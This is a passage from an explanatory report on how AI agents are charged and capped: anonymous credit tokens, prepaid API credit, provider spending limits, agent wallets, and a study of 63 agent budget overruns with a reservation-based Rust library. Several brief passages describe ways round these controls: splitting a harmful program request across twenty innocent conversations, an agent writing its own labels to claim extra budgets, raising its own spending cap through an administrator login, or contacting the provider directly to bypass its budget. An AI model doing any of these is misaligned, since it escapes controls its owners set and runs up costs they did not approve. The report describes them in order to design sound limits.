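GeldKarte's shadow accounts made it possible to check each card for forgery. Unlinkability rules this out for an ACT service, which, like Mondex's bank, can only compare the total credits it has issued with the total clients have spent. If somebody stole the signing key, forged credits could therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

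Abuse that consists of many acceptable requests is harder to deal with. Suppose an agent asks for the parts of a harmful program in twenty separate conversations, each innocent by itself. A provider with customer accounts could read the twenty requests together, while a provider using ACT would have to guess that they were related. Cloudflare acknowledges that some attack patterns may emerge only across many requests. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a related system that lets websites limit automated visitors without identifying them. Its April version lists what sites give up, including blocklists and audits of a bot's behaviour.

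Cloudflare's partial solution is to charge more for suspicious requests. A service might reserve 20 credits for each request, return 19 if the request looks harmless, and keep all 20 if it doesn't. A client with 100 credits could then make 81 harmless requests but only 5 suspicious ones. The balance roughly reflects the client's past behaviour, although the service can't see the balance. If the service is confident that a request is part of an attack, it can also withhold the new credential, which cancels the client's remaining credits.

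Both measures require the service to judge each request when it arrives. If an investigator realises a week later that a request was part of an attack, the service can't use the credential to find the client's other requests or to cancel its remaining credits. The client can also buy new credits, unless somebody checks who is buying.

Honest clients can't prove that they deserved a refund, and complaining may mean giving up their anonymity. Crapis and Buterin try to reduce the temptation to cheat by having clients put down a second deposit, which the server can destroy if they break its rules but can't keep. A public record shows how often the server destroys these deposits.

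The exchange seems worthwhile when the problem is the number of requests, as with a bot that floods a website, because the site then mainly needs a count. It is a poor exchange when the danger comes from what the requests accomplish together.

### Working systems and drafts

Privacy Pass's single-use signatures are widely used. According to Mozilla (2026), Apple uses the protocol to let customers into its private AI computing service without linking their activity to their identity. Chrome uses it to hide users' network addresses, and the search engine Kagi uses it for private searches.

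ACT is at an earlier stage. Google has published a complete implementation, which it labels beta. Cloudflare's demonstration in October 2025 gave an agent a credential for three requests, and the agent used one each time it fetched a pizza menu. Schlesinger reported in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, slides for an IETF meeting, that Cloudflare and Google were "exploring deployment to rate limit AI agents".

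Cloudflare also timed ACT against RSA blind signatures and Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), a rival design that gives each client a fixed number of requests. The first row of the table shows Cloudflare's figure for one RSA signature multiplied by a thousand.

| | RSA blind signatures | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server time to issue 1,000 uses | 2,690 ms | 1.35 ms | 0.25 ms |
| Server time per use | 0.04 ms | 0.74 ms | 1.79 ms |
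| Data the client sends per use | 300 bytes | 288 bytes | 1,867 bytes |
| Several requests at once | Yes | Yes | No |
| Site can cancel unused requests | No | No | Yes |

Less than two milliseconds per request is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to answer. The ban on simultaneous requests matters more for agents, which often work on several things at once. A client must wait for its change before it can spend again, so an agent with five parallel jobs would need five credentials. This wait also lets the service cancel a credential by refusing to give the change.

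Neither design is a finished standard. *Privacy Pass (privacypass) Internet Drafts*, a 2026 listing, shows ARC as a project of the responsible IETF working group. The IETF's page for the second version of ACT, from February 2026, still lists it as an individual proposal. Schlesinger and Katz posted the first version six months earlier.

The most ambitious plan is Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which Cloudflare announced in June 2026 with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. In Mozilla's sketch, a business that already knows a user, such as one that sells them a subscription, vouches for them anonymously. Another website then gives the user an ACT-based credential with a hidden counter. An AI agent could carry its user's credential, or the agent's operator could vouch for it.

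The website knows that a business it trusts has vouched for the user, but not which one. It must therefore give every newcomer the same starting balance, in practice one low enough for the least reliable business on its list. Websites could also raise a client's balance for good behaviour. The February 2026 draft of ACT doesn't allow this, because a service can return no more than the client has just spent. If PACT adds it, clients will be able to spend more than their starting balance.

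Manic (2026) reported in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* that PACT was not yet live at the end of July. In November, Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) was still describing the problem of AI agents that hide their users from websites and proposing that companies work on it together.

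## Prepaid API credit, spending caps and agent wallets

Customers of commercial model providers can buy credit in advance. An agent's software attaches an API key to each request it sends through the provider's application programming interface (API). The key is an access token that points to the provider's record of the customer's credit. Prepaid API credit is therefore account-based, like the American phone cards that carried only a PIN.

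### How a request becomes a charge

Suppose a provider charges $3 per million model tokens the model reads and $15 per million it writes. Rereading text cached from an earlier request costs only $0.30 per million. (These prices are invented, but the structure is common.) An agent resends a conversation of 40,000 model tokens, 30,000 of them cached, and the model writes 2,000.

1. The provider looks up the API key, finds the account and checks that it has credit left and has not reached a limit.
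2. The model reads the conversation and writes its answer.
3. The provider counts the model tokens. The 10,000 new ones cost 3 cents, the 30,000 cached ones 0.9 cents and the 2,000 written ones 3 cents.
4. The provider deducts 6.9 cents from the balance.

The written text includes any reasoning the model does before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*, the setting that limits an answer's length counts this reasoning too. Anthropic doesn't charge for failed requests, but its *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* says the customer still pays if their software disconnects during a request that would otherwise have succeeded. Shutting down an agent therefore doesn't cancel the cost of the request it has just sent.

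The price of a model token can also change from one request to the next. Redpanda sells a gateway, a program that passes requests from agents to model providers. Redpanda's *Set Up Budgets* lists several things that alter the rate, including faster processing and, for some models, very long conversations. Providers also change their list prices. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. An unchanged $100 cap on that model then covered five times as many model tokens as before.

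As with the phone cards' PINs, copies of an API key all draw on the same credit, and the provider can cancel a stolen key. But until it does, the thief can spend everything the account can, including later top-ups.

OpenAI's *Service credit terms* state that a credit balance is not a "stored value account". Customers can't transfer the credit and normally can't get a refund. The credit expires after a year, and OpenAI may cancel the balance if it closes the account. The "stored value" clause is meant to settle the credit's legal status, but it also accurately describes how the credit works.

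### When $5 of credit runs out

Some API providers may keep accepting requests after the balance runs out, whereas a card terminal would refuse the purchase. OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* warns that access may continue for a while after the credit is used up. The account then shows a negative balance, which OpenAI deducts from the customer's next purchase. OpenAI tells customers not to rely on prepaid credit to cut off access instantly.

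In April 2026 a software engineer posted *[CRITICAL BILLING BUG] $563.88 debt accrued on a $5 Prepaid Account* on OpenAI's developer forum. The engineer had left an agent called OpenClaw running on a server with $5 of prepaid credit, and the balance fell to minus $563.88. The billing records listed more than 23 million model tokens after the credit ran out, but the server's own logs showed OpenAI refusing requests. A support representative replied that prepaid credit does not always act as an immediate hard stop.

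This is one customer's account, and it doesn't establish which requests produced the charges. But the support reply is consistent with OpenAI's documentation, which gives no maximum for the negative balance. A customer who prepays therefore can't know in advance the most they could be charged.

### Alerts, refusals, pauses and fallbacks

An alert notifies somebody but lets the agent carry on, while a hard cap blocks further use. Companies have used words like "limit" and "budget" for both, and OpenAI's project limits seem to have been both at different times. When they appeared in May 2024, the programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *OpenAI*, quoted the company's promise that requests over the limit "will be rejected". He concluded that he could finally put an odd public demo online without risking bankruptcy. Customers in a later forum thread, *Project limits not being respected*, found that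 their limits did not stop spending, and one reply explained that a budget was not a hard cap. On 22 July 2026, OpenAI added limits that do block requests.

The next table shows what five companies' products do when spending reaches a limit, as of late 2026. It draws on OpenAI's *Spend limits*, Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the documentation for AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* and Cloudflare's *Spend limits*. Cloudflare's product is a gateway like Redpanda's.

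| Company | What one limit covers | What happens at the limit | What restores use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An organisation, a project or one API key | Refuses requests | A new month, or a higher limit |
| Anthropic | An organisation or one of its workspaces | Refuses requests | A new month, or a higher limit |
| AWS | A project | Pauses the project and stops everything in it | A higher limit |
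| Google Cloud | One service within one project | Pauses new use of that service | A new month, or a person who lifts the cap |
| Cloudflare | Any mix of models, providers and labels | Refuses requests, or sends them to a cheaper model | A new day, week or month |

Anthropic also sets monthly spending caps that customers can't raise themselves. The caps for its three standard tiers are $500, $1,000 and $200,000, and a customer can choose any lower figure.

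A refusal stops an agent from using the model but doesn't affect the customer's other systems, whereas a pause at AWS also stops the project's servers and databases. If the customer does nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data. About four days before AWS expects the project to reach its limit, an optional control can shut down whatever costs most. If that is reserved capacity for a model the customer has trained, AWS deletes the model, and the customer has to train it again. A spending limit can therefore cause losses that the spending total doesn't include.

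Cloudflare's fallback avoids the interruption. When an agent has used up its budget for an expensive model, the gateway sends its requests to a cheaper one. Cloudflare (2026) presented this as a way to keep engineers working after they hit a cap. But capping the expensive model does not limit total spending. An agent that has spent its $100 can keep spending at the lower price for the rest of the month, unless the customer also caps the cheaper model. The agent also keeps its permissions, so a weaker model may make decisions that the customer meant for a stronger one.

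### Use that escapes the count

A spending cap limits only the usage counted towards it. Anthropic warns that a limit on an organisation's default workspace may miss some usage, including sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. The organisation-wide limit does cover those sessions.

Cloudflare's gateway can give each agent a separate budget based on a label the customer's software attaches to every request. Cloudflare acknowledged at launch that the gateway doesn't verify the labels it receives. If an agent can write its own labels and each new label comes with a $10 budget, the agent can spend $1,000 by using a hundred labels. This resembles the copying problem with electronic purses, except that the agent doesn't need to break any cryptography. Cloudflare's remedy is to have a separate login system supply the identity.

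On Redpanda's gateway, deleting and recreating an agent's individual limit doesn't give it a fresh budget, as long as a default limit exists. But if the gateway can't read the budgets or the current spending, it lets the request through, whereas a card terminal that couldn't read the balance would refuse the sale. This keeps customers' agents running during a fault in the accounting system, but leaves their spending uncapped until someone repairs it.

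### Why spending goes past a cap

Even a meter that counts all spending usually records it late. Cloudflare records the cost of a request only after it finishes, which means many requests that start together can all pass the spending check. When a cap is reached, Google Cloud lets requests that are already running finish, and charges for them. OpenAI says recorded spending can slightly exceed a hard limit before all its systems register that the limit has been reached.

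Let *C* be the cap, *s* the rate of spending per minute, *d* the delay in minutes before refusals begin, and *F* the remaining cost of requests still running at that point. The bill can reach

*C* + *s* × *d* + *F*.

Google's spending caps for its Gemini models in AI Studio, a tool for developers, launched with a delay of about ten minutes, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*. Customers pay for any use during the delay. With a $50 cap, an agent that spends $2 a minute and has $3 of requests running could cost $73. A hundred such agents sharing the cap could cost $2,350. Lowering the cap to $5 would reduce this only to $2,305, because the overrun depends on how fast the agents spend.

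Rate limits, which restrict use per minute, therefore affect the overrun more than the cap does, but they also leave some paid use uncounted. Anthropic charges for cached text but doesn't count it towards most of its input limits. In its example, a limit of 2 million model tokens a minute allows 10 million when 80% of the text is cached. At the invented prices above, the counted text would cost $6 a minute and the uncounted text another $2.40.

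Google reduces the delay by working from estimates. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, announced in July that caps for AI services would take effect within minutes, whereas ordinary billing data can take hours. The estimates use list prices, so a customer with a 20% discount and a $100 cap would lose access early, at a true cost of about $80. If someone lifts a cap after it has taken effect, it won't stop spending again that month unless they also raise the amount.

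A provider could prevent most of the overrun by reserving the maximum cost of each request before it starts, as Anonymous Credit Tokens allow.

### Should a hard cap be the default?

Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argued in October that services which charge by use should cut customers off at a set amount unless the customer chooses otherwise, because coding agents make it very easy to start things that cost money, such as web applications and calls to paid services. People who would never have set up a server can now have an agent do it. A warning email sent at midnight doesn't stop charges from building up while the customer is asleep.

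The usual objection to hard caps is that businesses don't want their services to fail because they reached a budget limit. *The Sky's the Limit* (2023), a debate about AWS that predates its current limits, noted that a business may need more capacity when outside events cause a surge in traffic. A hard cap would then shut a shop on its busiest day. It might also lead cautious customers to use less than they need. OpenAI and AWS both tell customers that reaching a limit can disrupt their services.

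Willison expects most businesses to prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000 or more. Those that don't could tick a clearly worded box to remove the cap and accept the charges. He offers no data on this, and preferences surely vary. An online shop that earns $10,000 an hour would lose more from two hours offline than from a $10,000 bill, while a student with a hobby project would lose almost nothing.

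The objection is weaker for agents than for shops, because customers can often cap agents separately. A business can leave its public website uncapped and put its coding agents in a separate project with a $200 limit. This works only if the agents don't have the website's API keys. The default still matters, because the people most likely to need a cap don't know they should set one.

Providers are moving slowly toward Willison's position. AWS announced its spending limits on 16 September 2026 and was still releasing them to a small number of customers. The limit must be at least $20 or AWS's estimate of the project's likely spending that month, whichever is higher. Someone who discovers a runaway project therefore has to stop the expensive parts before setting a low limit. OpenAI's setup form for prepaid credit has automatic top-up switched on by default, which works against a cap.

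### The wallet that refilled itself

In the summer of 2026, Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, checked his AI usage over dinner and found that a weekend of coding had cost him $1,000 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent*). He paid from a prepaid wallet that charged his card another $1,000 whenever the balance ran out. Many of his employees need approval to exceed their limits, but Jenkins has no limit.

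Jenkins was directing the agent from his phone, and he blamed the waste partly on the agent's mistakes and partly on his own habit of approving one suggestion after another. He called the cost annoying rather than serious, but nothing in the wallet would have stopped a larger bill.

If a wallet starts with *A* dollars and each refill adds *R*, total spending after *n* refills is at most

*A* + *n* × *R*.

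On an ordinary prepaid card, *n* goes up only when somebody decides to reload the card, and an empty balance stops the spending. With automatic top-up, an empty balance triggers another purchase, so the agent's spending raises *n*. An agent that spends $500 an hour would trigger a $1,000 refill every two hours, or $12,000 in a day. The refill amount determines how often the payment card is charged but does not limit the total.

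Some other limit then has to cap spending, such as the payment card's credit limit or a provider's monthly cap. OpenAI lets customers limit how much credit automatic top-ups can buy in a month. If the account already holds $200 of credit and the top-up limit is $300, the agent can spend about $500 that month, not counting any negative balance, unless someone buys more credit manually. Anthropic offers a monthly spending cap alongside automatic top-up for extra use on its paid Claude plans.

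### Wallets for paying other services

API credit buys only what one provider sells. An agent may also need to pay for a news article, a database search or another company's software, often a few cents at a time. x402, a protocol for such payments, is named after code 402, "Payment Required", a standard web server reply. The money is usually a digital currency such as USDC, which is designed to stay worth one dollar. A blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, records who owns it.

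In the simplest design, the agent's software holds the wallet's private key and signs payments itself. Anyone who steals that key can spend the whole balance and ignore any limit in the agent's code. Fireblocks, a company that looks after digital assets for businesses, offers a design in which the agent never has the key. A payment of 5 cents for an article goes like this:

1. The agent requests the article. The website replies with code 402, the price and the address to pay.
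2. The agent asks Fireblocks to sign a payment authorization.
3. Fireblocks checks the request against the customer's rules. These can include a maximum per payment, a maximum per hour or day, and a list of permitted recipients. Above a chosen amount, a person must approve the payment on their phone.
4. If the request passes, Fireblocks signs it with the private key and returns the signature.
5. The agent sends the signed authorization to the website.
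6. A payment service working for the website, called a facilitator, has the 5 cents transferred on the blockchain.

A Mondex chip kept the signing key from the cardholder by making it hard to extract. An agent wallet's key is kept on someone else's computers. An attacker who takes over the agent can get signatures only for payments the wallet's rules allow. The agent's own software sets no spending limit, and Fireblocks tells customers to rely on the wallet's rules instead.

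The wallet's balance is an entry in a ledger outside the agent, so it isn't stored value in the strict sense. The ledger also deals with double spending. Suppose a wallet holds $10 and the agent gets signatures for five payments of $4 before any of them settles. Each could pass a balance check, because signing doesn't set money aside. The blockchain will complete two payments and reject the other three. The owner still can't lose more than $10, but a website that delivered its goods before settlement may go unpaid.

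Fireblocks advises customers to keep little in each wallet and to refill it on a schedule. With $50 added every Monday, an agent can spend at most $50 a week on average, plus whatever the wallet held at the start. If the money runs out on Tuesday, the agent has to wait until the next Monday. Under Jenkins's arrangement, the wallet refills when it is empty, so the refills don't limit how fast the agent spends.

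### A funded wallet or a capped account

Suppose a company wants an agent to spend no more than $50. If it puts $50 in a wallet with no automatic refill, the agent can't spend more, even if the company's spending rules are badly written, because the blockchain won't transfer more than the wallet holds. If the company instead sets a $50 cap on an ordinary account that bills a payment card, and the cap takes effect ten minutes late, an agent spending $2 a minute will leave the company owing $70. Prepaid API credit falls between the two. The company pays first, but the provider may supply more than the company has paid for and record a debt.

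The capped account also has advantages. A company with 1,000 agents would have to set aside $50,000 to give each a $50 wallet, while an account charges only for what the agents use. A stolen API key can buy only the provider's services, but a wallet with loose rules can send money straight to a thief, and Fireblocks warns that nobody can reverse these payments. The customer may not get API credit back either, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't normally give refunds.

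A spending cap or wallet balance can't limit an agent that is able to change it. An agent with an administrator's login could raise its own cap or move more money into its wallet. OpenAI lets only people with the right permission change a spending limit, but an agent that works through its owner's logged-in browser may already have that permission. Fireblocks recommends that two people approve every change to a wallet's rules.

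## Sixty-three budget overruns, and a budget that cannot be copied

A provider's spending cap often covers a whole project or account and may take effect late. An agent's developer can also put a budget inside the program that runs the agent, so that the program checks the remaining budget before sending each request. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 cases in which agents ran up costs their users had not intended. Khan then wrote a budget that a program cannot copy and compared it with the limits developers already use.

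### How Khan found the overruns

Khan searched 21 projects' public issue trackers, where users report faults and developers reply, for terms including "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". Most of the projects are frameworks for building agents, such as LangChain and CrewAI. Each had at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, and either offered a setting to limit costs or already had a report of runaway spending.

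Out of 167 candidate reports from 2023 to April 2026, Khan kept 110 and counted 63 of them as confirmed overruns. The other 47 are supporting entries: 28 in which a developer admitted that the framework lacked a working budget, 14 requests for a budget feature, and 5 mixed cases. The largest loss was about $2,150, which one user spent by accident.

Khan found these cases by searching for failure words, so they show how agents overspend but not how often, and the paper makes no claim about how many do. Khan also checked 20 popular agent projects chosen without failure words and found similar reports in 12. This makes it less likely that the search terms created the pattern, but it still doesn't give a rate, because nobody knows how many people ran these agents without trouble.

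The market research firm IDC (2026) found that 67% of enterprises had exceeded their budgets for agents by more than 10% in the past year. This figure doesn't measure how often software faults cause overruns, since a company can also exceed its budget because its staff used the agents more than it expected.

Two raters sorted Khan's reports into four classes: bugs the developers had fixed, bugs they hadn't fixed, statements by the developers, and feature requests. They agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, or 89.4%. Raters who assigned the same proportions of labels at random would agree about 35% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

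(0.894 − 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.35) = 0.837.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.837 is high. But it doesn't support the figure of 63, because Khan separated confirmed overruns from supporting entries in another step, and the published labels aren't enough to reconstruct that split. The raters agreed much less about what had gone wrong. Their kappa for Khan's eight mechanisms was only 0.44, partly because many reports involve more than one.

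### What went wrong

The table gives an example of each of seven mechanisms. The remaining 13 reports concern storage. The counts are approximate because agreement between raters was low.

| Mechanism | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loop | 27 | A LangGraph agent kept trying again after an error |
| Poor cost records | 22 | Usage figures in Pydantic AI were missing or wrong |
| Growing conversation | 13 | A monitoring feature in Mastra sent a model up to 2 million model tokens in one call |
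| No working budget | 12 | An example in Pydantic AI's own documentation failed under its default limit |
| Delegation | 11 | Several sub-agents checked one balance before any of them recorded its spending |
| Ignored settings | 6 | A framework ignored a user's limit on retries |
| Images | 6 | LangChain inserted an image as text, which came to 254,201 model tokens, 31 times what the model could take |

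Several of these faults make one another worse. For example, an agent that retries a failed step usually resends the whole conversation, including the record of earlier failures, so each attempt costs more than the last.

Even the model companies' own tools had such faults. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days because of a loop in compaction, the step in which an agent shortens a long conversation to make room for more. *Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, describes much the same fault. The user had asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for a small change. For hours, the agent announced the change, compacted the conversation and announced the change again, until it had used up the user's weekly allowance. The allowance limited the loss, but the agent never finished the change.

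Khan found no case in which a budget had stopped an overrun before anyone paid for it. People rarely file bug reports about budgets that worked, which weakens this evidence.

### Why a step limit doesn't limit money

Many frameworks let developers limit how many steps an agent takes, and some developers rely on this to control costs. The trouble is that steps don't have a fixed price. Suppose the first request contains *c* model tokens and each step adds *g* more to the conversation. After *n* steps the model has read

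*n* × *c* + *g* × *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

model tokens. Take an agent with a limit of 20 steps, a first request of 5,000 model tokens and a price of $3 per million. If each step adds 2,000 model tokens, the model reads 480,000 and the reading costs $1.44. If the agent opens long web pages that add 20,000 each time, the model reads 3.9 million and the reading costs $11.70. The step limit is the same in both cases.

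Adding up spending after each call works better, but the total can still exceed the budget. When an agent's recorded spending reaches its limit, Redpanda's gateway refuses the agent's next request. An agent that has spent $9.90 of a $10 budget can therefore still make a $2 request, which takes it to $11.90. The overrun is smaller than the cost of one request if the agent makes one request at a time, but if it makes ten at once, all ten may go through.

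Khan reproduced the LangGraph retry loop and ran it with a 2-cent budget under five existing methods. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen each counted steps against their own limit. The LiteLLM gateway and a small add-on, which Khan wrote in the style of a tool called AgentGuard, added up costs after each call. All five went over budget in 30 out of 30 runs. Khan's own method, which reserves money before each call, did not go over budget in any run.

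Khan had turned off most of the model's random variation, so thirty runs are close to one run repeated thirty times. Better evidence comes from 160 runs in which the model's answers could vary. In these, the reservation method never went over budget or refused a request it should have allowed.

A further test used three models and a budget of 0.54 cents. The table shows average spending as a share of that budget.

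| Method | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, limit of 20 | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI, limit of 5 | 80% | 1,395% | No run finished |
| AutoGen, limit of 4 | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| Add-on, checks after each call | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| LiteLLM, checks after each call | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Khan's reservation library | 12% | 0% | 34% |

CrewAI's five-step limit kept GPT-4o mini within budget, but Claude Haiku used almost fourteen times the budget. Claude finished the task before reaching the limit. With Llama, CrewAI stopped because of badly formed commands before the step limit could take effect.

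The tiny budget exaggerates the problem with checking afterwards. LiteLLM's 68% overrun with Claude was about a third of a cent, which would be less than 0.04% of a $10 budget. For one agent making cheap requests, checking after each call is probably good enough.

The 0% in the last row is also less impressive than it looks, because the library refused even Claude's first request. The most that request could cost was more than the whole budget. In separate runs without a cap, Claude stopped by itself after three steps, having spent about two-thirds of the budget, so the library may have refused a job that the budget could have covered.

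### Reserving the cost of a request

Khan's library reserves money for each request, much as Anonymous Credit Tokens can reserve credits. Suppose an agent has 50 cents left, and the provider charges $3 per million model tokens read and $15 per million written.

1. **Estimate.** The request is 20,000 bytes long. In ordinary text a model token covers at least one byte and usually several, so the request contains at most 20,000 model tokens, which would cost 6 cents. The program limits the answer to 4,000 model tokens, which would cost another 6 cents.
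2. **Set aside.** The program deducts 12 cents, leaving 38. If the agent had only 11 cents, the program would refuse here, without contacting the provider.
3. **Call.** The program sends the request, including the limit on the answer.
4. **Settle.** The provider reports that the model read 5,000 model tokens and wrote 1,000. The true cost is 3 cents.
5. **Refund.** The program returns 9 cents to the budget, which now stands at 47.

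Let *B* be the original budget, *S* the total cost of finished requests and *R* the money set aside for those still running. The program accepts a new request with a worst-case cost of *r* only if

*S* + *R* + *r* ≤ *B*.

If no request costs more than the program set aside for it, total spending can't exceed *B*, even with many requests running at once.

The example sets aside four times the true cost. Khan's standard estimate set aside 6.2 times the true cost on average, with a median of about 2.5 times. An estimate that adapts to earlier requests lowered the median to 2.1. Counting the model tokens exactly beforehand nearly eliminated the excess, but added between 0.7 and 3.9 seconds to each request.

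Each refund arrives when the request finishes, so a cautious estimate mainly causes trouble when many requests run at once or the budget is nearly empty. Khan added the library to Rig, a framework for building agents, and gave an agent 40 small tasks and 5 cents. The library allowed 22 tasks, which cost 4.04 cents, and refused the other 18. It was setting aside about 1.04 cents for a task, and only 0.96 cents remained. An average task cost about 0.18 cents, so the remaining money could have paid for about five more.

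### When the estimate or the usage report is wrong

The limit holds only under some conditions that the program can't enforce:

- The estimate of what the model will read is never too low.
- The provider never charges for more written text than the request allowed.
- Prices don't rise while the agent is running.
- The provider reports usage truthfully, because the refund depends on that report.

In Khan's own tests, a simulated Python version of the method with a cruder estimate spent 168% of the 0.54-cent budget with Claude and 153% with Llama, because it set aside too little for requests that included descriptions of the agent's tools. The estimate must also allow for text that providers may add to a request after it leaves the customer's program. A price cut like OpenAI's in July 2026 does no harm, but an increase makes every reservation too small until someone updates the price list.

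To test the effect of false usage reports, Khan simulated a provider that reported only half the real usage. Out of 1,000 sessions, 666 went over budget, and average spending was 14% above the budget. When the provider reported a fifth of the real usage, every session went over, and average spending was more than twice the budget. Comparing the program's records with the provider's bill after every three calls reduced the average overrun from 138% to 23%. Nothing suggests that providers underreport this badly. The problems actually reported are missing or wrong figures in Pydantic AI, and answers that a customer cancelled before the final usage count arrived.

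A developer who never takes refunds does not need truthful reports. In the example above, the agent would lose 12 cents of its budget for each 3-cent request. Khan's library already takes no refund when a call fails, even though a provider such as Anthropic may not charge for the failed call.

### Hidden reasoning

Khan argues that reasoning models break the condition about written text. These models work through a problem before they answer, and Anthropic charges for this reasoning even when it doesn't return the text. Khan estimates that hidden reasoning can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer, and writes that the limit on output doesn't cover it.

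The providers' documentation doesn't support that last point. OpenAI's output limit counts the reasoning too, and Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* describes a hard cap on the reasoning and the answer together. If a program sets this limit and reserves enough money to cover all of it, hidden reasoning doesn't cause an overrun.

Hidden tokens break programs that calculate the cost from the answer they receive. In *Why was max_tokens changed to max_completion_tokens?*, Atty explained on OpenAI's forum that one number had previously described both what the customer paid for and what they received. That stopped being true with the o1 models, so OpenAI renamed the setting to avoid misleading older programs. At $15 per million tokens, a visible answer of 500 tokens costs less than a cent, but adding 10,000 hidden tokens raises the cost to almost 16 cents.

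The limit also protects the budget by cutting the model off, sometimes before it has answered. In *O4-mini returns empty response because reasoning token used all the completion token*, a customer reported paying for 3,072 model tokens of reasoning and getting an empty reply. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* advises developers to allow at least 25,000 model tokens for reasoning and answer when they start using these models. At the same price, the program would have to set aside 37.5 cents for the output of each request, even if most requests cost 2 cents. Khan saw reservations of 12 to 40 times the true cost with this kind of model. Hidden reasoning therefore makes reservation wasteful, and an agent with a small budget may be unable to do any work.

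Khan suggests limiting reasoning separately, using a setting that some Anthropic models have. But Anthropic's *Extended thinking* calls the setting a target, which the model may not follow exactly, so the safe figure to reserve against is the limit on total output.

### Two sub-agents and one balance

Delegation causes a problem that a good estimate doesn't solve. Suppose an agent has $10 and hands parts of a job to two sub-agents, A and B, which share the balance. Each is about to make a $6 request.

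1. A checks the balance, sees $10 and sends its request.
2. While A waits for the answer, B checks the balance. It also sees $10, and sends its request.
3. A's answer arrives, and the program deducts $6, leaving $4.
4. B's answer arrives, and the program deducts another $6. The balance is now −$2.

Programmers call this a race, because the result depends on which operation happens first. It is a form of double spending, although nobody has copied a card or a credential. The code can look correct because each sub-agent checks the balance before it spends. But a model may take many seconds to answer, and other sub-agents can act on the old balance in the meantime.

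The usual remedy is a lock, which lets only one sub-agent at a time use the balance. A takes the lock, checks the balance, sets aside $6 and releases the lock before sending its request. B then finds only $4 left and has to wait or give up. A service that accepts Anonymous Credit Tokens needs the same protection for its list of serial numbers.

Khan tested this with three sub-agents, each making one call to Claude Haiku 4.5. The amounts in the table are in thousandths of a cent. Except in the last row, each call cost 23 and the program estimated 31.

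| Version | Budget | Calls allowed | Spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared balance, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, shared balance, lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, balance split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, balance split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, shared balance, lock | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

(The last version used a much shorter request, which is why it spent so little.)

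Without a lock, all three sub-agents read a balance of 60 and went ahead. The overrun was small because there were only three of them; a hundred would have spent 2,300. The same program never went over a budget of 69 or more, so a developer who tests with a generous budget may not notice the fault until someone lowers the budget or adds sub-agents.

The safe versions did less work. With a lock, the first sub-agent set aside 31, which left 29, too little for the others to start. Its refund then raised the balance to 37, so one of the others could have started if it had tried again. Splitting the balance is simple, but it gave each sub-agent 20, less than the estimate, so none of them could start, even though the full 60 would have covered the true cost of two calls.

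A lock is also useless if the sub-agents don't share a counter. Microsoft's *TokenOps* points out that gateways typically count spending by key, while one job may use several keys and providers. Its solution is to attach the job's identifier to every request, so that all of them count against one budget. Docker's software for running agents also lets developers set a single ceiling that covers every agent in a run, but a run has no budget unless somebody sets one.

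### Making a copied budget a compile error

Khan's library prevents the race differently, using a feature of the programming language Rust. Before a Rust program can run, a compiler translates it into machine code, rejecting programs that break certain rules. One rule is that each value has a single owner. After one part of a program passes a value to another, the first part normally can't use it again. Programmers can make exceptions for values that are safe to copy, such as ordinary numbers.

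A budget is just a number, so a program could normally copy it freely. Khan wraps the number in a new type, called Budget, that doesn't allow copying. The program can do only a few things with it:

- **Spend.** The program gives up the old budget and gets back a smaller one, along with a receipt for claiming a refund later.
- **Split.** The program gives up a $10 budget and gets, for example, one of $7 and one of $3.
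- **Merge.** The program gives up two budgets and gets one with their combined value.

An agent with $10 can split off $3 and give it to a sub-agent, so the two never hold the same dollar at the same time. If the sub-agent spends $1.80, it can return the remaining $1.20, which the agent merges with whatever it has left of its own $7.

Khan tried to get around this with three Rust programs. One gave the same budget to two sub-agents, one copied a budget, and one kept using the original after splitting it. The compiler rejected all three. The budget has an affine type, which means a program can use each value of that type at most once. The program can also leave a value unused, so if a sub-agent stops early without returning its $3, the rest of the program can't spend that money.

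Khan's type only has to stop a programmer from copying money by accident, which is easier than stopping a card's holder from copying it deliberately, as a Mondex chip had to. Any part of the program that can create a new budget can create unlimited money, so the library restricts which parts may do so. Khan doesn't present the type as a defence against attackers. An agent that can run its own commands and read the API key could bypass the budget by contacting the provider directly.

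### What the type adds to a correct counter

For a single agent, the type made no difference to spending. A four-line Python counter with the same estimate also stayed within budget in all 30 runs. With several sub-agents, the locked counters in Python and Rust did as well as the type, as did Agent Contracts, a system that checks budgets while the program runs. In all of these, reservation limits the spending.

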